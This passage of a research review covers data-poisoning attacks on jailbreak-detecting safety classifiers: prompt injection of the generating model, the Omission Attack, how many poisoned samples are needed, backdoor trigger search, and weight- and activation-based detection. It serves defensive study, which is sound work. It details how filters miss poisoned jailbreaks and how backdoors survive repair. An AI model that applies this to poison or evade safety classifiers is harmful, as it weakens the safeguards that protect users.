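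The strongest attacks in *Rapid Poison* rely on prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that a language model is only supposed to process. Huang and colleagues tested a filter modelled on an existing defence called PromptArmor, in which another language model checks each submission for hidden instructions. They gave it 300 ordinary PAIR jailbreaks and 18 poisoned ones for each of seven versions of the attack. The filter wrongly flagged 3.8% of the ordinary jailbreaks and missed 10.3% of the poisoned ones. It missed the most, 24%, in the attack that targets programming problems.

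Even so, the filter would make the attack much more expensive. Of 18 poisoned jailbreaks, about two would get through, and the generating model would turn them into six or seven training samples instead of 60. To get 18 past the filter, the attacker would have to submit about

18 / 0.103 ≈ 175

poisoned jailbreaks, which is more than half of the 300 PAIR references. With the version that the filter missed most often, 75 would be enough. Huang and colleagues don't report how a detector behaves after training on whatever passed the filter.

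They also had the filter cut out the hidden instructions so that the defender could still use the jailbreak. This mostly failed. Of the poisoned jailbreaks the filter caught, it deleted 35% entirely and left traces of the injected text in 56%.

Discarding every flagged submission would remove about 11 of the 300 ordinary jailbreaks. It would probably also let attackers keep the detector from training on a new jailbreak, by adding a suspicious instruction so that the filter discards it.

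### A generating model that ignores hidden instructions

The defender can also choose a generating model that is harder to manipulate. Huang and colleagues tried Meta SecAlign, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and extra training to resist prompt injection. It did not follow the hidden instructions, and the false positive rate in the attack on professional law fell from 98% to 0%.

They tested it only on this attack. The Omission Attack needs the same control over the generating model, so it should also fail if the model doesn't follow the attacker's instructions, but the paper doesn't test this.

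Huang and colleagues reply that their attack texts were fixed and written by hand, and that an attacker who adapts to the defence would do much better. They cite several recent papers that broke defences of this kind, including Meta SecAlign. This is a good reason not to treat 0% as a guarantee. They also believe automated attacks will eventually be able to take over any generating model, but they don't test this.

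Huang and colleagues expect a specialised rewriting model to resist injection better than the best general models but to write worse variants. They don't measure how well a detector trained on Meta SecAlign's variants catches new jailbreaks, so it's unclear whether this defence would weaken Rapid Response too much to be worth using. Resistance to injection also wouldn't stop the simpler attacks on names, which used no hidden instructions, though these had much less effect.

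### Checking the generated samples

If the generating model follows the attacker's instructions, it writes harmless text that is wrongly labelled "unsafe". A language model that compares each sample with its label should be able to find most of this text before training.

The detector can't do this job. Rapid Response collects jailbreaks that the current detector missed, so the detector may classify both a new jailbreak and a harmless question as safe. The defender needs a separate model that can spend more time on each sample.

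Huang and colleagues mention filtering the generated samples but don't test it. They object that the defender would have to define what a harmful sample should look like. A narrow definition would remove the diversity that makes the variants useful, and might remove some types of jailbreak altogether.

Their own results partly support this objection. The language model they used to judge submissions classified 10% of ordinary PAIR jailbreaks as harmless. One of these was a request hidden in a story about an invented council and the people it persecutes. A filter using the same judge would therefore tend to delete the best-disguised jailbreaks, which the detector most needs for training.

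The defender could use a narrower filter. Rapid Response gives the generating model a specific harmful request to build each variant around, so the filter could check whether the variant still contains that request. It would accept a jailbreak in any form but reject an unrelated question, such as one about contract law. The judge in *Rapid Poison* also compared submissions with their original goal, and it passed 89% of ordinary jailbreaks.

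Suppose a filter keeps 89% of real variants and 5% of harmless samples, though the 5% is a guess. Out of 2,940 real variants and 60 poisoned samples, it would keep about 2,617 real ones and 3 poisoned ones. The defender could generate more variants to replace the real ones the filter removed. The filter would also remove harmless requests that the generating model writes by accident, as it did in the original work on Rapid Response.

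An attacker who knew about the filter would have to use samples that really are harmful, which would probably weaken the attack considerably. This makes checking the generated samples the most promising of the untested defences. It works less well for encoded jailbreaks, because the checking model has to decode a message before judging it.

A defender could reject training samples that lower accuracy, as RONI did for spam, but this would help only if the defender's test queries happened to include the targeted subject or concept.

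### Balancing the training data

If some poisoned samples get through, the rest of the training set might still counteract them. In the three-feature example, a single unsafe sample with the concept made the detector catch harmful queries again. This suggests that defenders should add common harmless concepts to their unsafe samples.

The defender could do this by attaching a random harmless query to each jailbreak. The combined text is still harmful, so the label "unsafe" remains true. If the defender takes these queries from the same source as his safe samples, each concept will be about equally common in both classes.

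This is an inference from a toy model, and Huang and colleagues don't test it. But it is consistent with their view that the attack works only if the generated samples don't contain the concept.

Experiments with images offer some further support. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, used wrongly labelled images to put backdoors into image classifiers, then retrained the classifiers on data in which 10% of the images had the trigger and the correct label. For most types of trigger, this reduced the attack's success rate to roughly chance and hardly affected accuracy on ordinary images. But the researchers knew the trigger, while a defender against the Omission Attack would have to guess the concept.

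Random queries wouldn't cover rare concepts well. At most 0.1% of the safe samples in the experiments mentioned Harry Potter, so at most about three of 3,000 attached queries would mention it, compared with 60 stripped queries from the attacker. The defender could work from a list of concepts instead, but ten samples for each of 1,000 concepts would make 10,000 samples, more than the 6,000 in the whole training set, unless each sample contained several concepts.

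New false positives are also a risk. In the simpler attacks on names, real jailbreaks that mentioned an assistant were enough to make the detector flag some harmless queries about that assistant. The risk should be smaller if the concept is as common in safe samples as in unsafe ones.

The opposite approach is to add safe samples that lack the concept but otherwise resemble the stripped queries. In the three-feature example, enough of these would outweigh the poison. The evidence for this approach is weaker, because almost none of the 3,000 safe samples mentioned Harry Potter and the attack still worked. The attack on ordinary queries also succeeded, even though its poison came from the same source as the safe samples.

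Huang and colleagues conclude from the attack on ordinary queries that adding more harmless data may not be enough. They suspect it would have to outnumber the rest of the training data by orders of magnitude, which could make the detector slower to adapt to new jailbreaks. But they didn't try larger amounts, and other harmless data would be more useful than random queries. A defender could copy the attacker's method by removing concepts from harmless queries and labelling the results "safe". These samples would directly contradict the poison, but only if the defender removed the same concept as the attacker or one that leaves similar text behind.

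### Blocking one trigger may leave others

If the defender discovers that references to Harry Potter get harmful queries past his detector, he could retrain it on harmful queries that contain such references. The references would probably stop working, but Abad and colleagues, who did the same with images, mainly found that the backdoor can survive this retraining.

They argue that a backdoor doesn't depend on one exact pattern. The trigger moves an image's internal representation in a certain direction, and other changes to the image can move it the same way. They estimated this direction as

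d = mean of φ(x with trigger) − mean of φ(x)

where φ(x) is the network's representation of image x just before its final layer. For each test image, they then searched for a small change that made the target class more likely and also moved the representation along d. They call such changes alternative triggers.

Before searching for new triggers, they repaired some of the backdoored networks with two published methods. BAN retrains a network while disturbing its neurons, and NAD retrains it to imitate a clean network. On CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%, the success rates after repair were:

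| Trigger used in training | Original, after BAN | Alternative, after BAN | Original, after NAD | Alternative, after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 12% | 81% | 9% | 63% |
| Slight warping of the image | 9% | 82% | 10% | 68% |
| Blended picture | 9% | 87% | 8% | 79% |
| Different pattern for each image | 21% | 74% | 10% | 85% |

A defender who tested only the original trigger would have declared almost all of these networks repaired.

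However, the experiment doesn't show how much of this success depends on the backdoor. Small, carefully computed changes can make even an unpoisoned image classifier give almost any answer. Abad and colleagues don't report the same search on a clean network, so there is no baseline for the 63% to 87%. On backdoored networks, a standard search that ignored the direction d also succeeded in most cases. The attacker needs access to the network and must compute a new change for each image, whereas anyone can write a query about a famous book.

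Two studies of language models suggest that text backdoors can respond to more than the original trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ten substitute triggers for each of three attacks and found that these also produced harmful answers. The substitutes were made with simple rules for splitting words, so some may have been very similar to the originals.

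The other study, *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026), used a trigger with a meaning. It trained a model to answer harmful requests that mentioned Joe Biden under various names. Mentioning Donald Trump or Barack Obama then also got the model to answer, up to 97% of the time. The backdoor had apparently spread to prominent US politicians in general. But this type of model was easy to manipulate after the poisoning, and in one test the median random word had the same effect 53% of the time, so the backdoor may not account for all of the 97%.

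If concepts in the Omission Attack spread in the same way, a defender who blocked Harry Potter might also have to block other fantasy novels.

### Searching for an unknown trigger

The defender usually doesn't know the trigger, or even whether there is one. *ToxScreen* measures how hard triggers are to find. Hughes and colleagues built about 800 backdoored models, including safety classifiers that label harmful queries as safe when the trigger is present. Their defender can inspect the model and knows which behaviour to worry about, but doesn't have the training data or a clean copy of the model.

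The simplest method worked best. The researchers added each of about 24,000 words and word fragments to some 150 prompts, then ranked the entries by how often they caused the bad behaviour. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17. But the researchers had put the trigger on the list, so the search was certain to test it. A real defender might not list the right phrase, and trying every pair of the 24,000 entries would mean testing 576 million candidates.

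A candidate trigger's high success rate also doesn't prove that someone planted it. For one poisoned safety classifier, 97% of random candidates made it call harmful queries safe. Methods that construct triggers from the model's gradients produced ordinary jailbreaks and never found the planted trigger. In a companion post, Hughes, Xing and colleagues report that a score based on how strongly a word changes the model's reliance on particular weights found the trigger 42% of the time.

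The defender of a jailbreak detector is in a better position than this because he has the detector's previous version and knows to look for harmful queries that pass. He could add a sentence about each of 5,000 common topics to the same 20 harmful queries and compare the two versions' answers. When the added sentence was about Harry Potter, the unpoisoned detector would miss about one of the 20 queries and the poisoned one about 17. The test would take 100,000 queries per version, and the defender wouldn't need the attacker's exact words if the detector had learned a concept. The test would still miss a concept that wasn't on the list, and nobody has reported trying it against the Omission Attack.

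### Comparing the detector with a clean model

Other methods look for changes inside the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, measures how strongly retraining changed the weights that respond to each word fragment. The raw measurements are nearly useless, because any retraining of the same model changes similar things. Khilar therefore compares each fragment's score s with its scores in several clean retrained models:

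z = (s − mean of clean scores) / standard deviation of clean scores

In all 14 ordinary backdoored models, the fragment with the highest z was part of the trigger. The method failed when the attacker changed the training procedure to keep this score low. A one-class attacker can't do that, because he only supplies samples.

The Omission Attack might evade the method for a different reason. Khilar's poisoned samples contained the trigger, so training changed how the model responds to it. The stripped queries don't contain the concept, and the few safe samples that do may barely change the relevant weights. The 14 models also had well under a billion parameters each, compared with 12 billion for Llama Guard 4.

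Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, compare the models' internal activity instead. They train a clean model to imitate the suspect model on roughly 10,000 harmless prompts, then look for other prompts on which the two still differ. One of their test models had a Harry Potter backdoor, which made it quote the villain whenever a user expressed obsessive love for the books. On such prompts, the difference between the models was about 204 standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts, compared with about 4 on related prompts that didn't trigger the backdoor.

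The related prompts matter because a defender is more likely to have some of them than the trigger itself. However, the researchers had deliberately added a few groups of related prompts to their test collection, and they trained this backdoor directly, with the trigger in about 5% of the samples. In the Omission Attack, the hidden behaviour appears when a query is both harmful and about the concept, so a collection of ordinary prompts might contain nothing close enough to reveal it.

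## When a low poisoning rate is enough

The attackers in the previous sections needed to poison between 0.05% and 10% of the training set. The next table compares their attacks. Image and review classifiers have no unsafe class, so for them the table lists the class whose samples the attacker altered.

| Case | Class the attacker writes | Error caused | Do labels fit the content? | Poisoned samples | Result |
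|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm signatures, red herrings | Unsafe | False negatives | Yes | All of the unsafe class, at most 0.2% of all traffic samples | Every new copy passes until the red herrings run out |
| Spam filter, dictionary attack | Unsafe | False positives | Yes | 101 messages: 1% of all mail, 2% of spam | 36% of legitimate mail misclassified |
| Digits, faint brightening | One digit | Other digits read as that digit | Yes | 20% to 40% of the class, 2% to 4% of all images | 23% to 91% success |
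| Photographs, computed signal | Birds | Other objects read as birds | Yes | 25 images: 0.5% of the class, 0.05% of all images | 97% success |
| Photographs, whole class altered | Birds | Birds missed | Yes | 5,000 images: the whole class, 10% of all images | Almost all clean birds missed |
| Film reviews, reworded sentences | Positive | Negative reviews read as positive | Mostly | About 600 sentences: 1% of the set | About 100% success |
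| Malware, neutral values | Safe | False negatives | Yes | 6,000 files: 1% of all files, 2% of harmless ones | 97% of marked malware missed |
| Jailbreak detector, one name, format or subject | Unsafe | False positives | No | About 60 queries: 1% of the set, 2% of the unsafe class | 47% to 100% of targeted queries flagged |
| Jailbreak detector, ordinary queries | Unsafe | False positives | No | About 300 queries: 5% of the set, 10% of the unsafe class | 39% to 50% of harmless queries flagged |
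| Jailbreak detector, Omission Attack | Unsafe | False negatives | No | About 60 queries: 1% of the set, 2% of the unsafe class | 73% to 96% of plainly harmful queries with the concept missed |

The poisoned share of the whole training set is a poor measure of what an attacker needs. If Polygraph had collected ten times as much innocuous traffic, the poisoned share in the red herring attack would have fallen from 0.2% to about 0.02%, but the attacker would still have needed to write the entire unsafe class.

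The results aren't directly comparable either. The 36% for the spam filter is a share of all legitimate mail, while most of the other figures count only inputs with a feature the attacker chose.

### Number or share

Suppose 60 poisoned samples are enough in a training set of 6,000. In a set of 60,000, the attacker might need the same share, which is 600 samples, or 60 might still be enough.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested low poisoning rates on language models. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to each training set to teach the model to write gibberish after a trigger. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on twice the usual amount of text. They ran each combination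 three times, producing 72 models in total.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on every size of model. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest one, which trained on over 20 times as much clean text. The researchers measured success by comparing the perplexity, or unpredictability, of the model's text with and without the trigger. An increase of 50 meant noticeably worse text, and all the successful attacks raised perplexity by more than 200.

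The larger models differed in size as well as in training data. If large models learn from fewer examples, that could hide a diluting effect of the extra clean text. Some evidence suggests they do. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, trained 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on slightly poisoned data, and the larger ones generally learned the harmful behaviour faster. One of the eight model families, Gemma-2, probably showed the opposite trend. All the training sets had 5,000 examples, so the results don't show whether the number of poisoned samples or their share of the data mattered.

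Souly and colleagues ran two further experiments without varying the model. In the first, they continued training a model with 6.9 billion parameters and varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had been trained on by that point. In the second, they retrained a finished chat model to answer harmful requests that contained a trigger. A given number of poisoned samples had about the same effect with 1,000 clean samples as with 100,000.

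Most of the clean data added in that last experiment was ordinary, harmless instructions that had little to do with the attack. The number of harmful requests that the model learned to refuse always equalled the number of poisoned samples, so the experiment doesn't show whether a hundred times as many refusals would have weakened the backdoor.

In these experiments, the attacker writes both the trigger and the response the model should give, which is like choosing both the input and its label, so none of them is one-class poisoning. *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers* (Bowers, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern for safety classifiers, where a small and roughly constant number of mislabelled samples was enough whatever the size of the training set.

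### An attack that depends on the share

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Phantom Transfer*. They told a language model to favour a certain person, country or religion and had it write short answers to ordinary prompts. They then removed answers that referred to the favoured subject and trained other models on the rest. These models still learned the preference. Removing the references only hid the poison, whereas in the Omission Attack, removing references to a subject creates the backdoor.

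In one test, 2,000 poisoned answers mixed with 3,000 clean ones worked as well as 4,000 mixed with 6,000. If the number of poisoned answers had been decisive, the larger set should have worked better. But this test only doubled the data, whereas the clean data in Souly's retraining experiment grew a hundredfold.

Souly's models had to learn what to do after a trigger that hardly ever occurs in clean text, whereas Draganov's models had to change their preferences in general, and any clean answer can counteract that change. This difference could explain why only Draganov's attack depends on the share of poisoned data, but neither paper tests it. A direct test would compare training sets of different sizes using a version of Draganov and colleagues' attack that works only after a trigger.

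The spam filter shows how both patterns can arise in one classifier. In the worked example for SpamBayes, a word occurred in 1% of legitimate mail, and 101 attack messages raised its score to 0.66. Suppose the filter had trained on 50,000 legitimate and 50,000 spam messages instead of 5,000 of each. The same 101 messages would then raise the score only to

(50,000 × 101) / (50,000 × 101 + 50,101 × 500) ≈ 0.17

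The attacker would need about 1,010 messages to get back to 0.66, so for this word the share of poisoned messages matters. But if the word had never occurred in any mail, 101 messages would raise its score from 0.5 to over 0.99 in both training sets, because a new word's score depends only on the number of poisoned messages.

More generally, suppose a feature occurs in a share q of N safe samples and in no honest unsafe ones, and an attacker adds m unsafe samples with the feature. The unsafe share of all samples with the feature is then

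m / (m + qN)

If q is zero, the result is 1 no matter how large N is. If q is above zero, m has to grow in proportion to N.

In the earlier linear example, too, the attacker may need either a fixed number of stripped queries or a fixed share of the training set, depending on whether the defender adds up the errors or averages them. The example added them up over all samples, so the attacker needed more than 2λ stripped queries, where λ is the weight of the penalty on complicated rules. If the defender averages the errors instead and keeps λ the same, the attacker needs more than 2λn queries in a training set of n samples.

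### What this means for Rapid Response

Huang and colleagues used a single training set size, 6,000 samples, so their results fit both explanations.

The kind of poisoned sample can matter more than the amount. In the attack on multiple-choice questions, samples built from real exam questions caused false positive rates of 94% to 100% at a poisoning rate of 1%. When the samples were built from only a description of the format, the false positive rate stayed below 60% to 70% in many subjects, even at a poisoning rate of 5%.

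A defender who wants to dilute the poison would need to know whether the attack depends on the number of poisoned samples or on their share of the training set. In the experiments, 18 poisoned references produced about 60 training samples. If the defender had the generating model write twice as many variants of every reference and also doubled the safe data, the same references would produce about 120 poisoned samples, still 1% of the set. This would help the attacker if the attack depends on the number.

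Collecting more honest jailbreaks is safer because it lowers both the number of poisoned samples and their share of the set. With 600 PAIR references instead of 300, and still 1,000 PAIR samples, the attacker's 18 references would produce only 30 samples, or 0.5% of the set.

### Clean samples that contradict the false rule

The calculation with q suggests looking at the clean samples that share the poisoned feature rather than the whole training set. Bowen and colleagues explain clean-label poisoning in a similar way, using a region of possible inputs in which two classes are equally common. If the training set contains many extra samples from this region, all correctly labelled as one class, the model may learn that the region belongs mostly to that class.

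Suppose such a region contains 50 safe and 50 unsafe samples in a training set of 100,000. An attacker who adds 150 unsafe ones raises the unsafe share of the region from 50% to 80% while poisoning only 0.15% of the training set.

In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) measured how few poisoned samples are enough when hardly any clean samples interfere. They added a pattern to a few training images of one class and left the labels and the other classes unchanged, which matches one-class poisoning in the easy direction. The added pattern creates a spurious correlation, which is a link between a feature and a class that exists in the training data but has nothing to do with what the class means.

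After training, the researchers added the pattern to test images and counted how often the network's probability for the poisoned class rose by more than 0.1. When the pattern was strong random noise across the whole image, this happened significantly more often after only one to three of the 50,000 or 60,000 training images had been altered. Small patterns in one place had less effect.

This seems to conflict with the results of Barni and colleagues, who had to alter more than a thousand images of a digit. But a rise of 0.1 in a probability often doesn't change the prediction. Accuracy on images with the pattern dropped more clearly only after about 10 to 100 images were altered. The strongest noise also used the full range of brightness, while Barni's signal changed brightness by at most 30 of 255 levels. Noise this strong lowered accuracy even when the training set contained no altered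 images.

Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri also tried a natural feature, using photographs labeled with both the object and its setting, such as grass or autumn. They removed every training image with one of the settings, then put back a few that showed a single kind of object. In five of nine trials with ten such images, the network misclassified significantly more test images of other objects in that setting as the chosen object.

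They removed all other images of the setting, so no clean sample contradicted the false rule. They don't report a comparison with those images left in the training set. The experiment therefore shows that a few poisoned samples can be enough when no clean samples contradict them, but not how many contradicting samples would prevent the effect.

Their mathematical model gives some indication. It uses linear regression, and the effect of the pattern jumps as soon as the share of altered samples is above zero, provided that the ratio

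‖x_sp‖² / σ_sp²

is large. The numerator is the squared strength of the pattern, and the denominator is how much the same features vary in the data anyway. A rare pattern is thus easiest to learn if it uses features that otherwise hardly vary. In experiments, adding noise to the inputs or penalising large weights reduced the effect, but neither removed it completely.

The same reasoning accounts for much of the difference between the attacks in this report's table:

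| Attack | False rule | Clean samples that contradict it | What the attacker needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red herrings | A worm contains these tokens | Any worm without them | The whole unsafe class |
| Whole class altered | A bird has this noise | Any clean bird | Nearly the whole class |
| Ordinary queries | Everyday queries are unsafe | 3,000 safe queries | 5% of the set, for partial success |
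| Dictionary attack | These words indicate spam | Legitimate mail with the words | 1% of the set, but very common words still count as legitimate |
| One name | This name is unsafe | Few or no safe queries | 1% of the set |
| Omission Attack | This concept is safe | Probably very few harmful queries | 1% of the set |

A low poisoning rate can fail even when no clean samples contradict the poisoned ones. For example, no clean image contradicts the rule that a small artificial patch means "bird", but adding the patch to 25 correctly labelled birds hardly worked because the network could already recognise the birds. For a low rate to work, the poisoned samples must also be ones that the classifier would otherwise get wrong, or contain a signal that it already associates with the class.

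### Room for a second rule

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, ask when a backdoor is possible. They define the memorization capacity of a type of classifier as the largest number of separate groups of unusual inputs to which it can give any combination of labels while still classifying normal inputs correctly. Unusual inputs are ones that practically never occur in normal data.

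If this capacity is at least one for inputs with the triggers available to the attacker, a backdoor attack exists. If it is zero, no attack of the kind studied can succeed. For example, suppose a linear classifier has a weight for each of 10,000 features, but normal data uses only 9,000 of them. If the attacker can change any feature, the capacity is at least 1,000, and one of the unused features can serve as a trigger. The capacity is zero for some linear classifiers whose normal data fills the whole space of possible inputs.

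The attacker needs a number of samples m of at least about

C · (V + log(1/δ)) / ε

V is the VC dimension, a measure of how many different rules the classifier can express. ε is the share of triggered inputs on which the attack may fail, δ is the probability that the whole attack fails, and C is a constant. The number of clean samples doesn't appear in the formula, so the attack can succeed at an arbitrarily low poisoning rate. This agrees with Souly's results, but it doesn't explain why 250 documents were enough. A network with billions of weights has a very large VC dimension, so the formula would require far more.

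The proof assumes that some rule of the chosen type classifies all normal data correctly, that neither class is very rare, and that training picks a rule with as few errors as possible. The attacker takes samples of one class, adds the trigger, and labels them as the other class. Manoj and Blum treat clean-label attacks as a separate line of research.

The theorem therefore doesn't cover the attacks on spam filters or worm signatures. It comes closer to covering the attack on a name, in which harmless queries containing the name enter the training data labeled "unsafe". The defender assigns those labels, but that makes no difference to the proof. The theorem doesn't cover the Omission Attack, whose poisoned samples don't contain the trigger and have the opposite label from the one the attacker wants.

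The idea of spare room still applies to the linear example of the Omission Attack, because no clean sample combined harm with the concept. The classifier could therefore learn either label for that combination without misclassifying any clean sample.

Manoj and Blum also proved that removing poisoned samples and learning a classifier that resists backdoors are nearly equivalent problems, in that a method for one provides a method for the other. They assume that the defender knows which changes an attacker could make to an input. Those changes would be hard to list for a concept that can appear in any wording.

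### Triggers that look like ordinary features

A defender who wants to remove poisoned samples has to tell a trigger from a feature that belongs in the data. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that a defender cannot do this without assumptions about the data or the attack.

To support the argument, they pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and kept the label "cat". Adding a hat to other pictures then made the classifier more likely to classify them as cats. In another example, they left the training data unchanged, and adding a tennis ball to a picture of a fish made the classifier label it "tennis ball". Both the hat and the ball work as triggers, but only the hat comes from an attacker, and a real dataset could also contain cats with hats.

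The hat example is one-class poisoning with correct labels, in the easy direction. Khaddaj and colleagues also list what existing defences assume and how each assumption can fail:

| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Poisoned samples look different inside the network | The attacker designs them to blend in |
| The trigger has a certain form, such as a small change | A hat is large but looks natural |
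| Poisoned samples don't improve accuracy on clean data | Subtle clean-label samples may do so |
| Natural features that are common enough to outnumber the poison are sufficient for good accuracy | Many useful features are rare |

Comparing samples with their labels, as suggested earlier for jailbreak detectors, wouldn't help against the hats, because the labels are correct.

Khaddaj and colleagues propose an assumption of their own, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. Let g(k) be the model's average output on samples with a feature when the training set contains k such samples. The strength of the feature is then

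s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

In one experiment, researchers put a small square on 1% of the CIFAR-10 images, changed their labels, and trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data. Models trained on more of the poisoned images were more confident in the false label on other poisoned images, while their output on clean images stayed about the same. A defence based on this result finds and removes the training samples that contain the strongest feature.

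This defence might fail against the Omission Attack even if the concept has a strong effect, because no poisoned sample contains the concept. In the Harry Potter experiment, removing every sample with the concept would have removed at most three honest queries and none of the poisoned ones. The defence could still work if the stripped queries share another strong feature, such as a common way of asking for a story. Khaddaj and colleagues don't study this kind of attack.

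### Poison that leaves little trace

Some defences, called spectral tests, look for unusual patterns in how strongly changes in a model's input affect its output. In *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, Granziol (2026) analyses when these tests miss a backdoor. He uses kernel ridge regression, which can stand in for very wide neural networks and is simple enough for exact proofs.

If the poisoned samples form a cluster and have wrong labels, they make the model's output curve sharply in one direction. A test can look for this spike in curvature, whose size grows with the square of the attack's effect, so an attack with half the effect leaves a spike a quarter as large. For nonlinear models, Granziol also found what he calls a near-clone regime, in which the attack keeps a substantial effect while the spike shrinks towards zero. The test then can't detect the attack, whatever threshold the defender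 sets.

Training the model to react less to small changes in its input weakens the poison, especially when the training data also includes varied copies of the images, but it makes the model worse at fitting ordinary data. Experiments with linear models and image networks agreed with the theory, and attacks often succeeded before the spike became visible.

The proof assumes wrong labels, so it doesn't apply to strict clean-label attacks. The Omission Attack's stripped queries do have wrong labels, but they lack the trigger. The theory also describes small, continuous changes to an input, which make sense for pixels but not for words. To apply it to a jailbreak detector, researchers would have to measure how the model reacts to changes in its internal representation of a query and check whether the concept produces a spike there.
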